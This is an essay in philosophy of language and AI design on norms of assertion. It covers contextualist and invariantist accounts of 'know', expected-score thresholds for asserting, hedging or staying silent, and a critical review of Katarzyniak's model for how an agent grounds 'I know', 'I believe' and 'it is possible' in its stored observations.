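Contextualism has trouble explaining why people don't treat "know" like other words whose standards shift with context. If you call Kansas flat and someone points to a small hill, you can explain that you meant it has no mountains, and the disagreement is over. Hardly anyone would settle an argument about the door by saying "I meant that I knew it by mailbox standards." Contextualists reply that competent speakers can be partly unaware of how their own words work. But they also need speakers to be sensitive enough to the shift to adjust what they say, and it is hard to defend both claims.

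Mikkel Gerken and Sanford Goldberg keep the meaning of "know" fixed and let the standard for assertion vary. Gerken's norm, which *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* (Gerken and Petersen) compares with its rivals, requires a speaker's grounds for p to be strong enough for the conversation. The husband may therefore know in both cases that the door is locked, but be in a position to say so only in the first. In other conversations, a speaker may assert p on grounds too weak for knowledge.

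Goldberg adds that the standard depends partly on what everyone in the conversation could reasonably take to be mutually believed about their interests, the information they need, and how good the information on the subject is likely to be, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the car, the wife has made her needs plain, so both of them can see that a remembered click isn't enough. The standard can also fall where everyone knows that good evidence is scarce, as in a philosophy seminar, so a speaker there can assert things on fairly weak grounds.

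In *Reasonable Assertions*, McKinnon (2012) keeps the rule constant and lets context determine what satisfies it. The speaker needs adequate reasons, and the right conventional and practical features must be present. A remembered click is an adequate reason on the way to the mailbox but not in the car, and a court might require more still. McKinnon compares asserting with betting. A bet is good if it maximizes the bettor's expected gain given the evidence, even if it loses. Someone with real doubts may therefore shout "That's your train. Run!" if missing the train would be dire and running for the wrong one wouldn't be.

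McKinnon also allows teachers to assert things they know to be false, such as the Bohr model of the atom, if students can justifiably believe them and will learn from them. Designers should be wary of copying this rule, because it would let a machine assert claims that its own evidence contradicts whenever they seem instructive.

Clarke argues in *Assertion, Belief, and Context* that belief itself changes with context. On his account, to believe p in a context is to rule out every possibility one takes seriously there in which p is false. Nobody is thinking about faulty bolts on the way to the mailbox, so the husband believes the door is locked. In the car, his wife raises that possibility and he can't rule it out, so he no longer believes the door is locked. If he repeated "It's locked", he would be insincere as well as rash.

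Clarke quotes a similar case from Robert Nozick. If someone asked Nozick to list the people in the philosophy building who aren't child molesters, he would include a new junior colleague without hesitation. But if he needed someone to look after his young child for two weeks, he would start to consider how likely he was to be wrong.

Clarke's argument starts from the link between sincerity and belief. Amanda sees a large gull in a garden and says "It's a Black-Backed Gull." Inland, where she thinks everyone assumes that the Great Black-Backed Gull doesn't occur, she means to convey that the bird is a Lesser Black-Backed Gull. Near the sea, the same sentence would leave open which of the two species it is. What she must believe to be sincere therefore depends on which possibilities are taken seriously, and Clarke concludes that whether she believes "it's a Black-Backed Gull" depends on this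 too. The argument supports a role for possibilities more directly than a role for stakes. It also has an awkward consequence for a machine, since anyone could make it lose its beliefs by listing far-fetched faults until it took them seriously.

Gerken's and Goldberg's version is the easiest of these to build, because the designer can represent the standard as a single number that moves.

### Deriving an assertion threshold

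McKinnon's comparison with betting suggests how to find that number. Suppose an agent has credence c in a claim. It scores +1 if it asserts the claim and the claim is true, loses k points if it asserts the claim and the claim is false, and scores 0 if it stays silent. Its average score for asserting is

c − k(1 − c).

This is greater than 0 exactly when c > k/(1 + k). A designer who wants the agent to assert only above some threshold t therefore needs k/(1 + k) = t, which gives

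k = t/(1 − t).

| Threshold t | Penalty k for a false claim | Average score for asserting at credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

Suppose the husband's credence that the door is locked is 0.95 in both cases. On the way to the mailbox, the harm of a false answer is about equal to the benefit of a true one, so the threshold is 0.5 and he can say "It's locked." In the car, a true answer saves a short drive back, while a false one might let burglars empty the house. If the harm is 50 times the benefit, the threshold is 50/51, or about 0.98, and he should not say it.

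The threshold depends on the ratio of loss to gain, so raising the stakes doesn't always raise it. If a false answer does a hundred times as much harm and a true one a hundred times as much good, the threshold stays the same. It even falls if silence does harm. Suppose a true assertion gains 1 point, a false one loses 3, and silence scores 0. The agent then needs a credence c above 0.75 to assert. If silence instead loses 1 point, asserting is better whenever 4c − 3 > −1, so the threshold drops to 0.5. The person shouting about the train is in this situation.

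The rule also relies on the agent's own credences, so a strict threshold protects hearers only if those credences are roughly accurate. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.95 in many claims, but only 70% of them are true. Under a penalty of 9, it will assert them all and lose an average of 2 points per claim. Whether language models obey a threshold at all has to be tested experimentally.

### Hedging as a third option

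The husband in the car neither repeats his claim nor says nothing. To include his choice in the calculation, suppose that a flat claim still pays +1 if true and −3 if false, and a hedge such as "I think it's locked" pays +0.6 or −0.5. The hedge does less good when true because the hearer can rely on it less, and less harm when false for the same reason. The average scores are

flat claim: c − 3(1 − c) = 4c − 3

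hedge: 0.6c − 0.5(1 − c) = 1.1c − 0.5

| Credence | Flat claim | Hedge | Silence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.40 | −0.06 | 0 | Silence |
| 0.6 | −0.60 | +0.16 | 0 | Hedge |
| 0.8 | +0.20 | +0.38 | 0 | Hedge |
| 0.9 | +0.60 | +0.49 | 0 | Flat claim |

Hedging beats silence when c is above 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. A flat claim beats a hedge when 4c − 3 > 1.1c − 0.5, which means c must be above 2.5/2.9, or about 0.86. If the agent couldn't hedge, it would make the flat claim whenever c was above 0.75. Having the option to hedge therefore raises the standard for the flat claim, even though the stakes haven't changed.

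With these numbers, a robot that can hedge in either direction will never stay silent on a yes-or-no question. Either p or not-p always has a credence of at least 0.5, and hedging towards the likelier answer has an expected score of at least 0.05. A designer who wants the robot to abstain sometimes has to make a false hedge lose more points than a true one gains. That also stops the robot from saying "probably" about a claim with a credence of 0.46.

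The pay-offs assume that a hedge commits the speaker to less than a flat claim does, but philosophers have to explain what the hedge does commit the speaker to. Read literally, "I think it's locked" is about the husband's mind, so it is true if he thinks the door is locked, even if the door is unlocked. On that reading, a chatbot could begin every sentence with "I think" and be answerable only for what it says about its own state.

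But English grammar suggests that someone who replies to a challenge by moving from "p" to "I think p" is retreating without changing the subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can say "John is, I believe, in his office" or put "I believe" at the end, just as they can with "probably". "John is, I know, in his office" sounds oddly redundant. A phrase that can be inserted this way seems to adjust how firmly the speaker asserts the claim, and the sentence is still about John.

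Turri describes the commitment as a deposit of credibility. A speaker stakes some credibility with each claim and gets it back only if the claim met the appropriate epistemic standard. A speaker stakes nothing by guessing blindly, a little by conjecturing, more by asserting, and the most by swearing or guaranteeing. A hedged assertion requires a smaller deposit than a plain one, but someone who hedges without grounds still loses it. Turri concedes that this order is rough, and that it isn't clear whether a confident conjecture requires a smaller deposit than a qualified assertion.

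More speculatively, Turri suggests that hedges get stronger when the stakes rise. In the car, "It's locked" would amount to a guarantee, so "I think it's locked" may serve as a plain assertion. If he is right, hearers rely on the phrase more in the car than at the mailbox, and a false hedge does more harm there. Suppose both penalties triple, to −9 for a false flat claim and −1.5 for a false hedge. The agent then needs a credence of about 0.71 to hedge and about 0.95 to speak flatly. At a credence of 0.6, it should now say nothing, whereas before it should have hedged, because even a claim prefaced with "I think" is now too risky.

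### Is the extra demand about evidence or about prudence?

In an example of Jessica Brown's that Gerken and Petersen discuss, a student doesn't understand why a surgeon consults the patient's record before removing a kidney. The student is told that the surgeon does know which kidney it is but should still check, because removing the wrong one would be terrible. If that's right, knowledge isn't always enough for acting, and similar examples suggest that it isn't always enough for asserting. One reply is that the surgeon has good enough grounds but also has a professional duty to check. To avoid this reply, Gerken moved the example to a minefield, where nobody has such a duty. Another reply is that the surgeon doesn't know which kidney it is, because the stakes are so high.

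Simion argues that a standard that varies with practical stakes can't be *epistemic*. An epistemic norm should serve an epistemic good, usually taken to be truth or knowledge. Burglaries in the neighbourhood don't make a memory of turning a key any less likely to be right, so demanding more evidence because of them doesn't seem to serve truth. If the good is knowledge, the husband needs more evidence in the car only if knowing takes more evidence there, which is the conclusion Gerken and Goldberg wanted to avoid.

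The part of this argument about truth is too hasty. A higher threshold makes an agent's assertions more likely to be true, but it also leaves more truths unsaid. Avoiding error and passing on truths are both epistemic goods, and it's hard to see what purely epistemic consideration would determine how to weigh them against each other. Practical stakes could determine that weighting without replacing either good.

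Simion also considers a third goal, giving hearers information they can act on. What counts as such information would naturally vary with the stakes. She objects that speakers would then need no grounds at all when nothing depends on the answer, as in small talk about the weather. The threshold formula has the same consequence, because the threshold approaches 0 as the penalty k does, and the agent may then say anything. The obvious repair is a minimum standard that applies even when nothing is at stake, but Simion thinks such a minimum needs its own justification. There is a fairly good one for machines, since they can rarely be sure that nothing depends on their answers.

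Elsewhere Simion suggests that demands like the one on the surgeon come from prudential or moral norms that happen to have epistemic content. "Check the record before you operate" would then be a rule of medicine about what the surgeon must have looked at. The distinction matters for a robot's design, even if an engineer may not care which kind of norm the robot has broken. The stakes may affect what the robot says, but they should not affect its credences. If its credence that a pump's warning light works fell from 0.95 to 0.6 merely because the pump was dangerous, it would give a wrong answer to an engineer who asked how reliable the light was.

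### Whose stakes count?

In the door case, the speaker and hearer share the risk and both know what it is. In Stewart Cohen's airport case, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hearers face a risk that the speaker doesn't share or know about. Smith looks at an itinerary from a travel agent and tells another passenger that he knows the flight stops in Chicago. Mary and John, who have to make a very important business contact at the Chicago airport, overhear him. They consider that the itinerary might contain a misprint, agree that Smith doesn't really know, and go to ask the airline.

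Contextualists can say that both sides are right, since each uses "know" by its own standards. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley hold that whether Smith knows depends on his own practical situation, so Mary and John's meeting is irrelevant. MacFarlane ties the standard to the context of whoever is assessing the claim, so Mary and John can correctly judge Smith's remark differently from the passenger he was answering. Under Goldberg's norm, the standard for Smith doesn't rise to meet Mary and John's needs, because they aren't part of the conversation.

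This excuses Smith, which seems fair for a passenger making conversation. It is much less reassuring for a system that answers the public, because a large share of its audience may be in Mary and John's position and the system can't identify them. A proposal by David Henderson, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits this situation better, though it concerns people who vouch for sources. He proposes that someone who vouches for a source to a group with a single practical project should adopt that group's interests. If many different groups may draw on the source, the source must be able to rule out every alternative that would matter to any of them, including those with the most to lose.

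Henderson's demand can deprive most readers of a useful answer. Suppose everyone gains 1 point if an answer is true, but if it is false, a tenth of its readers lose 9 points and the rest lose 1. To protect the first group, the system needs a credence above 0.9. At a credence of 0.7 it would stay silent, and nine readers in ten would miss an average gain of 0.4 points each. The system could instead maximize the average score over all readers. The average penalty for a false answer is 1.8 points, so it would answer at any credence above 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64. But at 0.7, each high-stakes reader would lose 2 points on average.

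Neither choice is attractive, and a better guess about who is reading would help only a little. The system can avoid most of the problem by stating how strong its grounds are, for example that claims like this one turn out to be true about seven times in ten. Readers can then apply their own thresholds. This works only if the figure is accurate and readers know how to use it, and many people in a hurry will not.

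### One answer for the apprentice and another for the engineer

If the standard for assertion rises with the stakes, an agent that can see the stakes may give different answers on the same evidence. Suppose a robot's credence that a pump's light tracks its heat is 0.85. An apprentice practising on the gauges asks whether it does. A false answer would do about as much harm as a true one would do good, so the robot says "yes". An engineer who is about to leave the pump unattended overnight asks the same question, but now a false answer would do nine times as much harm as a true one would do good. The threshold for saying "yes" is therefore 0.9, so the robot replies that the light has matched the heat in every reading so far but that it can't be sure.

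These answers are compatible because the robot declined to repeat its flat claim but didn't deny it. A problem arises if the apprentice tells the engineer, "The robot says the light works," because the engineer then hears the flat claim outside the circumstances that made it permissible.

Timothy Williamson and Hawthorne raise a related worry about contextualism, because people store and pass on claims about what someone knows and later use them where other standards apply. The problem is rather worse for the robot, which on DeRose's account could truly tell the apprentice "I know" and, a minute later, truly tell the engineer "I don't know", with the same log in memory. Anyone who heard both would think one was false. A robot whose standard for assertion moves can explain itself more naturally, by telling the engineer that its grounds were the same throughout and that it spoke more freely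 to the apprentice because little depended on the answer.

If users get vaguer replies when they mention that a lot depends on the answer, some will learn not to mention it. A possible remedy is to check further, as the husband in the car offers to do when he weakens his claim. High stakes are usually a reason to get more evidence, so a robot that can take a few more readings should do so before it hedges.

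### The invariantist reply

DeRose's argument looks like a problem for invariantists who accept the knowledge norm, because they hold that the standard for knowing doesn't shift with the speaker's context. Turri answers that the standard for assertion doesn't shift either. Instead, the husband in the car would be performing a different speech act if he answered again. A speaker can use "yes" to assert, promise, swear or apologize, depending on the question. By asking again after mentioning the burglaries, the wife challenges her husband to stand by his words, and if he repeated "It's locked," he would be guaranteeing it. Turri's preferred view is that a speaker may guarantee p only if they know that they know p. The husband still knows that the door is locked, but he can't meet that condition.

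People evidently keep track of such changes. Once a witness has taken an oath, everyone understands her answers about the case as sworn testimony, but nobody thinks she is swearing when she tells the prosecutor that she can't hear. Turri also imagines a community of mute people who write on small blackboards. They assert in yellow chalk, and a hearer who needs a guarantee hands the speaker purple chalk to trace over the words. In the car, the wife's speech serves the same purpose as the purple chalk.

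Adam Leite's *How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist* argues that DeRose makes a different mistake, equivocating on "warranted assertability". An assertion may be warranted because it satisfies the rule of assertion, or because it is appropriate overall. The burglaries may change what is appropriate overall without changing what the rule requires.

Psychology could explain the airport case without any shift in standards. Jennifer Nagel notes that we expect people with a lot at stake to look harder before making up their minds, and that we tend to overestimate how much others share our worries. Mary and John may therefore judge Smith by their own concerns and think he is being hasty, although he knows where the flight stops.

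Vollet argues in *Certainty and Assertion* that speakers must be epistemically certain of what they assert, and that the meaning of "certain" shifts with context while the meaning of "know" does not. This seems easier to accept than a shifting "know", since people readily say that something is certain enough for one purpose but not for another.

In a conversation like the one in the car, a robot should act much the same whichever of these accounts is correct. If "It's locked" would be a guarantee, and a guarantee requires better grounds than an assertion, the robot still needs those better grounds before it says those words. The accounts differ when the stakes are hidden. On Turri's view, the standard for a plain answer rises only when someone asks the speaker to vouch for it, in a way that both of them understand. The robot could then use one fixed standard for ordinary answers and a higher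 one for answers to a challenge. That is simpler than estimating everyone's stakes, and it suits a conversation in which the engineer can ask "Are you sure?" It works much less well for a printed notice or an automatic summary, because readers may take a plain statement as a guarantee and have no way to ask the speaker to vouch for it.

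## How can an agent's observations decide between "I know", "I believe" and "it is possible"?

An assertion threshold applies to a credence, but a robot whose memory holds only a log of 24 pump readings has no credences yet. Its designer could compute credences from the log, or write a rule that maps the log directly to a phrase such as "I believe that". Radosław Katarzyniak and his colleagues in Wrocław, Poland, have worked on such direct rules for about two decades. Theirs is the most developed account of how an artificial speaker can use its own observations to decide how strongly to state a claim.

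Katarzyniak's *The Language Grounding Problem and its Relation to the Internal Structure* (2005) gives a rule for claims of the form "p if and only if q". The engineer's question, whether the light is on exactly when the pump is hot, has this form because "exactly when" means "if and only if".

### What the agent stores

In this model the world consists of objects that have or lack certain properties. The pump is one object, and its two properties are that its light is on and that it is hot. Each time the agent observes the world, it stores a record with two sets for every property P:

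P⁺(t), the objects that the agent saw to have P at time t

P⁻(t), the objects that the agent saw to lack P at time t

No object can be in both sets, but an object can be in neither, which is how the model represents missing observations. Suppose the thermometer fails during a reading while the light is on. The pump then goes into the "light on" set but neither of the temperature sets. The robot has recorded nothing about the temperature, which is different from recording that the pump was cool.

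The agent keeps the observations it is processing now in one store and all its other records in another. Katarzyniak calls these stores conscious and non-conscious, and cites Freud on how unconscious material can influence a person's behaviour without the person experiencing it. An artificial agent needs the division because the program that chooses its words may have a small working memory or slow access to a large database, so it can't process every observation at once.

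Suppose the robot is processing its latest six readings and has archived the other 18. All 24 readings are complete, so each falls into one of four classes.

| Class | Being processed | Archived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: light on, pump hot | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| C2: light on, pump cool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C3: light off, pump hot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C4: light off, pump cool | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Readings in C1 and C4 match the claim that the light is on exactly when the pump is hot. A reading in C2 or C3 would not match it. A reading taken while the thermometer was broken would belong to none of the classes, and the robot would not count it.

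### From counts to a phrase

Let G1 and G4 be the number of readings in C1 and C4, counting both stores. The relative grounding value of the claim is

λ = G1/(G1 + G4).

For the pump, this is 18/(18 + 6) = 0.75.

The numerator counts only readings in which both properties are present. Katarzyniak's reason is that readings in which both are absent also support the claim, but less directly, since the sentence names the properties themselves. A speaker who wanted to stress their absence would say "the light is off exactly when the pump is cool" instead.

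The agent compares λ with four increasing modality thresholds, all strictly between 0 and 1. The lower two mark the range for "it is possible that", and the upper two mark the range for "I believe that". For the robot, let the thresholds be 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.95. The 2005 conditions are then as follows.

| Phrase | Mismatches in either store | C1 readings being processed | C1 readings archived | λ |
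|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is possible that" | None | At least one | At least one | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| "I believe that" | None | At least one | At least one | 0.6 to 0.95 |
| "I know that" | None | At least one | None | Any value |

The robot has no mismatches, C1 readings in both stores, and a λ of 0.75. It may therefore say "I believe that the light is on exactly when the pump is hot." It may not say "I know" because 14 of its C1 readings are archived, or "it is possible" because its λ is too high.

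Katarzyniak leaves the threshold values to the community of speakers. Each agent acquires its own while learning the language, and these values need to be similar enough across the population for agents to understand one another. Stakes aren't part of the conditions, so the robot would give the apprentice and the engineer the same answer. A designer who wanted the robot to be more careful with the engineer would have to raise the thresholds for that conversation.

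The condition for "I know" doesn't depend on λ. In this model, an agent's uncertainty comes only from its archive, the observations that influence it but that it can't inspect directly. Katarzyniak argues that an agent without an archive would have all the relevant observations in view, so it would be certain and have no use for "I believe" or "it is possible".

The definition doesn't quite match that explanation, because it requires the archive to contain no C1 readings but sets no such condition on C4. If the robot kept all 18 C1 readings in view and archived the six others, it could say "I know" while a quarter of its evidence was out of view.

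To establish that λ is 0.75 and that no archived reading is a mismatch, the robot has to count what is in the archive. After that, it's hard to see what it could still be uncertain of about the log. Katarzyniak suggests that the archive should supply only approximate generalizations to the program that chooses the words, but the 2005 conditions use exact counts.

### Satisfaction without truth

Katarzyniak's epistemic satisfaction is a relation between a sentence and the agent's stored experience, and it can hold whether or not the claim is true. Logicians usually follow Alfred Tarski in treating satisfaction as a relation between a sentence and the world, so the world satisfies "the light is on" if the light is on.

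If the light failed during a minute that no sensor recorded, the log still satisfies "I believe that the light is on exactly when the pump is hot", even though the claim is false. If the light works perfectly but the robot has just arrived with an empty log, the claim is true, but under the 2005 definition the robot is not allowed to use any of the three phrases.

Katarzyniak regards the two relations as complementary. Tarski's definition assumes that someone understands the sentence and so knows how to compare it with the world. Epistemic satisfaction describes how the agent understands the sentence, by linking the words to the experience that gives them their meaning for the agent.

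The robot can therefore follow the rule by consulting only its log, but the phrases no longer mean quite what they usually do. An agent can meet Katarzyniak's condition for "I know" and be wrong. The model also has no beliefs apart from patterns in the stored observations, so it cannot represent Stella, the creationist who taught evolution because of the evidence. Nor can it represent a robot whose planning software treats a light as unreliable when its log supports the claim that the light works. If that robot said "I believe the light works", it would meet the model's condition for saying so while acting as if the light did not work.

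### Four logs that test the definition

In the smallest log that permits any assertion, the robot has taken one reading, with the light on and the pump hot. While it is processing that reading and the archive is empty, the robot meets every condition for "I know".

This is intended, given that only inaccessible observations can make the agent uncertain. It is a poor answer to the engineer all the same, because one reading tells her almost nothing about how the light behaves when the pump cools down. (The ratio wouldn't help here, since it is the same for one C1 reading as for a thousand.)

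Next, suppose the pump was hot and the light was on in all 18 readings, and each store holds some of those readings. Then λ is 18/18 = 1, above the belief ceiling of 0.95. The archived readings rule out "I know", so the robot may not use any of the three phrases.

This seems to be an accident of the definition. Katarzyniak says that high values go with belief, and gives no reason for silence at the highest value. A light that was stuck on would have produced the same log, which could justify the silence, but that reason would also rule out "I know" after a single reading. It is hard to accept that a robot with one reading may say "I know" but must fall silent if it archives that reading and takes another just like it. And if the robot has 18 C1 readings, adding one C4 reading lowers λ to 18/19, or about 0.947, and lets it say "I believe".

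In a third log, the pump was hot with the light on in 12 readings and cool with the light off in the other 12. The value is 0.5, which lies between the ranges for possibility and belief, so again no phrase applies. The 2005 definition always leaves a gap between these ranges because it requires the upper threshold for possibility to be below the lower threshold for belief. *On Some Properties of Grounding Nonuniform Sets of Modal Conjunctions* (Katarzyniak, 2006) treated the gap as an open question. A designer could make the two thresholds equal or add a phrase for the values in between.

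Closing the gap wouldn't fix the underlying problem. The engineer wants to know how well the light tracks the heat, but when there are no mismatches, λ is just the share of readings in which the pump was hot. If the pump rests most of the time, the log might have two C1 readings and 22 C4 readings. The light has then been right all 24 times, but λ is 2/24, or about 0.08, so the robot isn't allowed to say even "it is possible".

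Reversing the sentence shows the same problem. If the robot builds the ratio for "the light is off exactly when the pump is cool" in the corresponding way, its original log gives 6/24 = 0.25. The robot would then believe one sentence and consider the other only possible, even though the two are logically equivalent.

Finally, if the original log also contains a mismatch, a reading with the light off and the pump hot, the robot can no longer use any of the three phrases, however many matches it has. This is intended, because a single counterexample refutes an "exactly when" claim. Katarzyniak nevertheless calls this form of the condition "rather arbitrary", since one could also consider which store the mismatch is in.

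Banning all three phrases after a counterexample is more reasonable than leaving the robot silent. A robot that has seen a counterexample has excellent grounds for answering "no", but the model's language has only the three graded phrases and no way to simply deny an equivalence. The ban also relies on good sensors. If one faulty reading in 18,000 shows a hot pump with the light off, the robot can no longer say even that the regularity is possible.

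### What the later versions changed

Katarzyniak, Lorkiewicz and Więcek (2017), in *Some Notes on Extracting Linguistic Summaries Built with Epistemic Modalities*, replaced the ratio. They imagine an agent with a database whose size it knows but whose contents it hasn't read. It retrieves the records one at a time, and at each step it reports what it can say about the whole database. The new value, which they call relative grounding strength, is

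λ = matches processed so far / all stored readings.

Both kinds of match now count equally, so "on exactly when hot" and "off exactly when cool" always have the same value. A mismatch rules out the three phrases only after the agent has processed it. The agent also only needs to know the archive's size, which removes the practical difficulty with the 2005 version.

*A Note on Nonemptiness of Cognitive Semantics for Linguistic Representations* (Katarzyniak and Więcek, 2018) revises the thresholds so that the range for possibility starts at 0 and ends where the range for belief begins, and belief extends to just below 1. The agent may say "I know" when it has processed everything, has found no mismatch, and has seen at least one case with both properties present.

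With a single threshold of 0.6, the robot would go through its 24 matching readings like this.

| Readings processed | λ | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | 0 to 0.58 | "It is possible that" |
| 15 to 23 | 0.63 to 0.96 | "I believe that" |
| 24 | 1 | "I know that" |

The 2018 paper also fixes an inconsistency in the 2017 paper. In one of the 2017 examples, the agent has processed three of five records, all with both properties present, which gives a value of 0.6 against a threshold of 0.5. The agent says that it believes "p if and only if q" but finds "not-p if and only if not-q" only possible, because it hasn't yet seen a case where both properties are absent. The distinction is sensible, but under the 2017 conditions a value of 0.6 is too high for "it is possible". The 2018 definition adds a clause that permits the phrase whenever the agent hasn't processed a case of the relevant kind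 and has found no mismatch. As a result, an agent with an empty log may say "it is possible", which is harmless if hearers take it to mean only that nothing in the log rules out the claim.

The later versions deal with most of the awkward logs.

| Log | 2005 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| One C1 reading, in view, nothing archived | "I know" | "I know" |
| 18 C1 readings and no C4, in both stores | Nothing | "It is possible" or "I believe", depending on how many the robot has processed |
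| 12 C1 and 12 C4 readings, in both stores | Nothing | The same |
| The original 24 readings and one mismatch | Nothing | Nothing once the robot has processed the mismatch |

The first row hasn't changed, and Katarzyniak and colleagues clearly intend to keep it. Their agent processes each record as soon as it arrives, and they treat the agent as certain at every stage. Katarzyniak and Więcek make the intended meaning clearer by beginning each sentence in their list with "According to all that I have experienced". "I know" means that the agent has gone through its whole record and that everything in it fits.

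The new ratio therefore measures how much of its data the agent has read. This makes sense for a huge database that the agent must summarize before it has finished reading. It is much less useful for the pump, because a computer can read 24 entries almost instantly, and the robot would go straight to "I know". The engineer wants a hedge to mean that the light might fail, but in these versions it means only that the robot hasn't finished reading its log. The robot would do better to say the preface aloud and drop "I know": "In all 24 readings I have, the light was on exactly when the pump was hot."

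### What the simulations showed

Katarzyniak and colleagues tried out their definitions on two invented databases of five records each, with the possibility ceiling and the belief floor both set at 0.5. In the first database, two records were incomplete and didn't count. The agent initially found all four combinations possible, including "p if and only if not-q". The first complete record, in which both properties were present, ruled out the combinations it contradicted and raised the value for "p if and only if q" to 1/3. The second complete record, in which both properties were absent, raised that value to 2/3, and the agent said "I believe". After the third, it said "I know".

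In the second database, the agent said "I believe" after three records. The fourth record didn't fit the claim, and the agent said nothing. It still used none of the phrases after a fifth record that did fit.

The program also processed 1984 voting records from the US House of Representatives to test whether members supported one measure exactly when they supported another. For a freeze on physicians' fees and a budget resolution, it reported that the pattern was possible until it had processed half the data. At 60% and 70% it output "I believe", and by 80% it had found a mismatch and stopped making assertions about the pattern. For aid to El Salvador and aid to the Nicaraguan contras, using only Democrats' votes, it had stopped by the halfway point.

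In the one case where the program reached "I believe" on real data, the claim was false of its own database. Such errors are partly a result of the threshold. Suppose a database contains a single mismatch in a random position and the belief threshold is 0.5. In half of all possible orders, the program checks the first half of the database without finding the mismatch, and then says "I believe" about a false claim. With three mismatches, this still happens about one time in eight. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the rate for a single mismatch to one in ten. A designer can use this calculation to choose a threshold, which the Wrocław papers leave to linguistic convention.

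Katarzyniak and Więcek say that the phrases behaved as common sense suggests they should in the earlier simulations. But those simulations compared the program's output with its designers' expectations. They didn't test whether human speakers with the same records would choose the same words.

The 2018 paper proves that for each phrase and each of the four combinations, some database state permits its use. If the agent has processed k matches and has m readings left, the value is k/(k + m). This value is in the range for possibility when m is large enough relative to k, in the range for belief when k is large enough relative to m, and equal to 1 when m = 0. The result is quite limited, because a rule that assigned the phrases at random would also satisfy it.

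### Claims with "and"

The model works better for a different question. Suppose the robot is in the corridor and can't see the pump, and the engineer asks whether the light is on and the pump is hot now. In *Grounding and extracting modal responses in cognitive agents*, Katarzyniak and Pieczynska-Kuchtiak (2004) studied questions like this, where the agent lacks information about an object's current state and has to answer from past experience.

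In the 2006 version, the grounding value for each combination is its share of all complete readings. For "the light is on and the pump is hot" it is

λ = G1/(G1 + G2 + G3 + G4) = 18/24 = 0.75.

For "the light is off and the pump is cool", the value is 6/24 = 0.25. The agent can use "I believe" or "it is possible" only if it is not observing either property now, is processing at least one past reading that fits the sentence, and has a value in the right range. With its original thresholds, the robot may say "I believe that the light is on and the pump is hot" and "it is possible that the light is off and the pump is cool".

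The value is still 0.75, but here it is the proportion of past occasions on which the sentence would have been true, which is a reasonable guide to whether it is true now. A mismatch also no longer has a drastic effect. Adding one changes the values to 18/25 = 0.72, 6/25 = 0.24 and 1/25 = 0.04, and the robot may still say both sentences.

An agent may say "I know" when it is observing both properties now, or when it isn't observing them but every complete reading it has ever taken fits the sentence. Katarzyniak gives the unhedged sentence the same conditions, so the agent may assert something flatly only when it may also claim to know it. This resembles Williamson's knowledge norm, but the second condition allows flat assertions that Williamson would reject. A robot that has only ever seen the pump hot may state, without looking, that it is hot now. Under a similar rule for single properties,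 someone whose lottery ticket had lost every week so far could say flatly, before hearing the result, that this week's had lost too.

### What the theorems guarantee

An agent that produces several of these sentences at once should not sound confused. Katarzyniak therefore lists combinations that ordinary speakers would reject, such as "I know that the light is on and the pump is hot, but it is possible that the light is off and the pump is cool," and combinations they would accept, such as believing one thing while finding others possible. He proves in 18 theorems that the agent can never produce the rejected combinations, and that it can produce the accepted ones with suitable thresholds and observations.

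Some of this follows from the definitions alone. If every reading fits one combination, the other three have a value of 0, so "I know" can't occur alongside any claim about the others. The rest depends on the thresholds and is easy to calculate because the four values add up to 1.

Setting the belief floor above 1/2 is enough to keep the agent from believing two incompatible things, since their values would add up to more than 1. If the agent should be able to believe one combination while finding the other three possible, the possibility floor must be below 1/6, because the believed combination leaves less than 1/2 for the other three together. For the agent to find all four combinations possible when it has seen them equally often, 1/4 must lie within the range for possibility.

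Katarzyniak combines these requirements with two others, which ensure that the agent moves smoothly from one set of sentences to the next as evidence accumulates:

0 < possibility floor < 1/6 < 1/2 < possibility ceiling ≤ belief floor < 1 − 3 × possibility floor < belief ceiling < 1.

The robot's thresholds of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.95 meet all of these conditions except that the possibility ceiling, 0.4, should be above 1/2. Raising it to 0.59 would satisfy the formula and nearly close the gap. But the robot would then say "it is possible that the light is on and the pump is hot" when this had been true in 58% of its readings, which understates the evidence so much that it could mislead the engineer.

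The theorems are only as good as the list of acceptable combinations, which rests on Katarzyniak's own sense of ordinary usage. One debatable rule is that the agent may never say both "I believe that p" and "it is possible that p", which makes "possible" mean "merely possible". People often avoid the weaker phrase when they could use the stronger one, but they don't contradict themselves if they use both, as in "It's possible that she's at home, and in fact I believe she is".

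The theorems also concern only how the agent's sentences relate to one another. They would still hold for a robot with a broken thermometer, whose sentences would be consistent but wrong about the pump.

### Documents, conditionals and categories

Later work applies the same method to other kinds of claim. Katarzyniak, Lorkiewicz and Krejcar, in *Linguistic Alerts in Information Filtering Systems* (2016), designed a system that tells executives about new documents before anyone has analysed them. It uses easily obtained facts, such as a document's author and origin, to find already indexed documents with the same features. The grounding value for a subject is the share of these documents that are about it. If 30 out of 40 earlier reports from an author were about pumps, the value for the next one is 0.75, and with the robot's thresholds the system would report, "I believe it is about pumps."

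This is a better use of the phrases than summarizing a log. The uncertainty is about a document the system hasn't analysed, and the executive can open the document to check whether the alert was right.

Conditionals such as "if the light is on, the pump is hot" are harder to handle. Skorupa (2013) extended the model to them in *Grounding of modal conditionals in agent systems*. In elementary logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so every entry in a log where the light was never on would support this one. Skorupa argues that the sentence requires more in ordinary language. It suggests that the two halves are connected and that the speaker doesn't know whether the light is on.

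Skorupa therefore defines three versions of epistemic satisfaction for conditionals. The broadest is close to the logician's conditional, and the other two add a filter that brings them closer to ordinary usage. A phrase such as "it is possible" can come before the whole conditional, as in "it is possible that if the light is on, the pump is hot", or before its second part, as in "if the light is on, it is possible that the pump is hot". As with conjunctions, theorems identify the thresholds that keep the agent's sentences consistent.

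One of Skorupa's applications gives tips to mushroom pickers in the form of conditional sentences. Here, thresholds that stop the program from contradicting itself may still be far too low for advising someone who is about to eat a mushroom.

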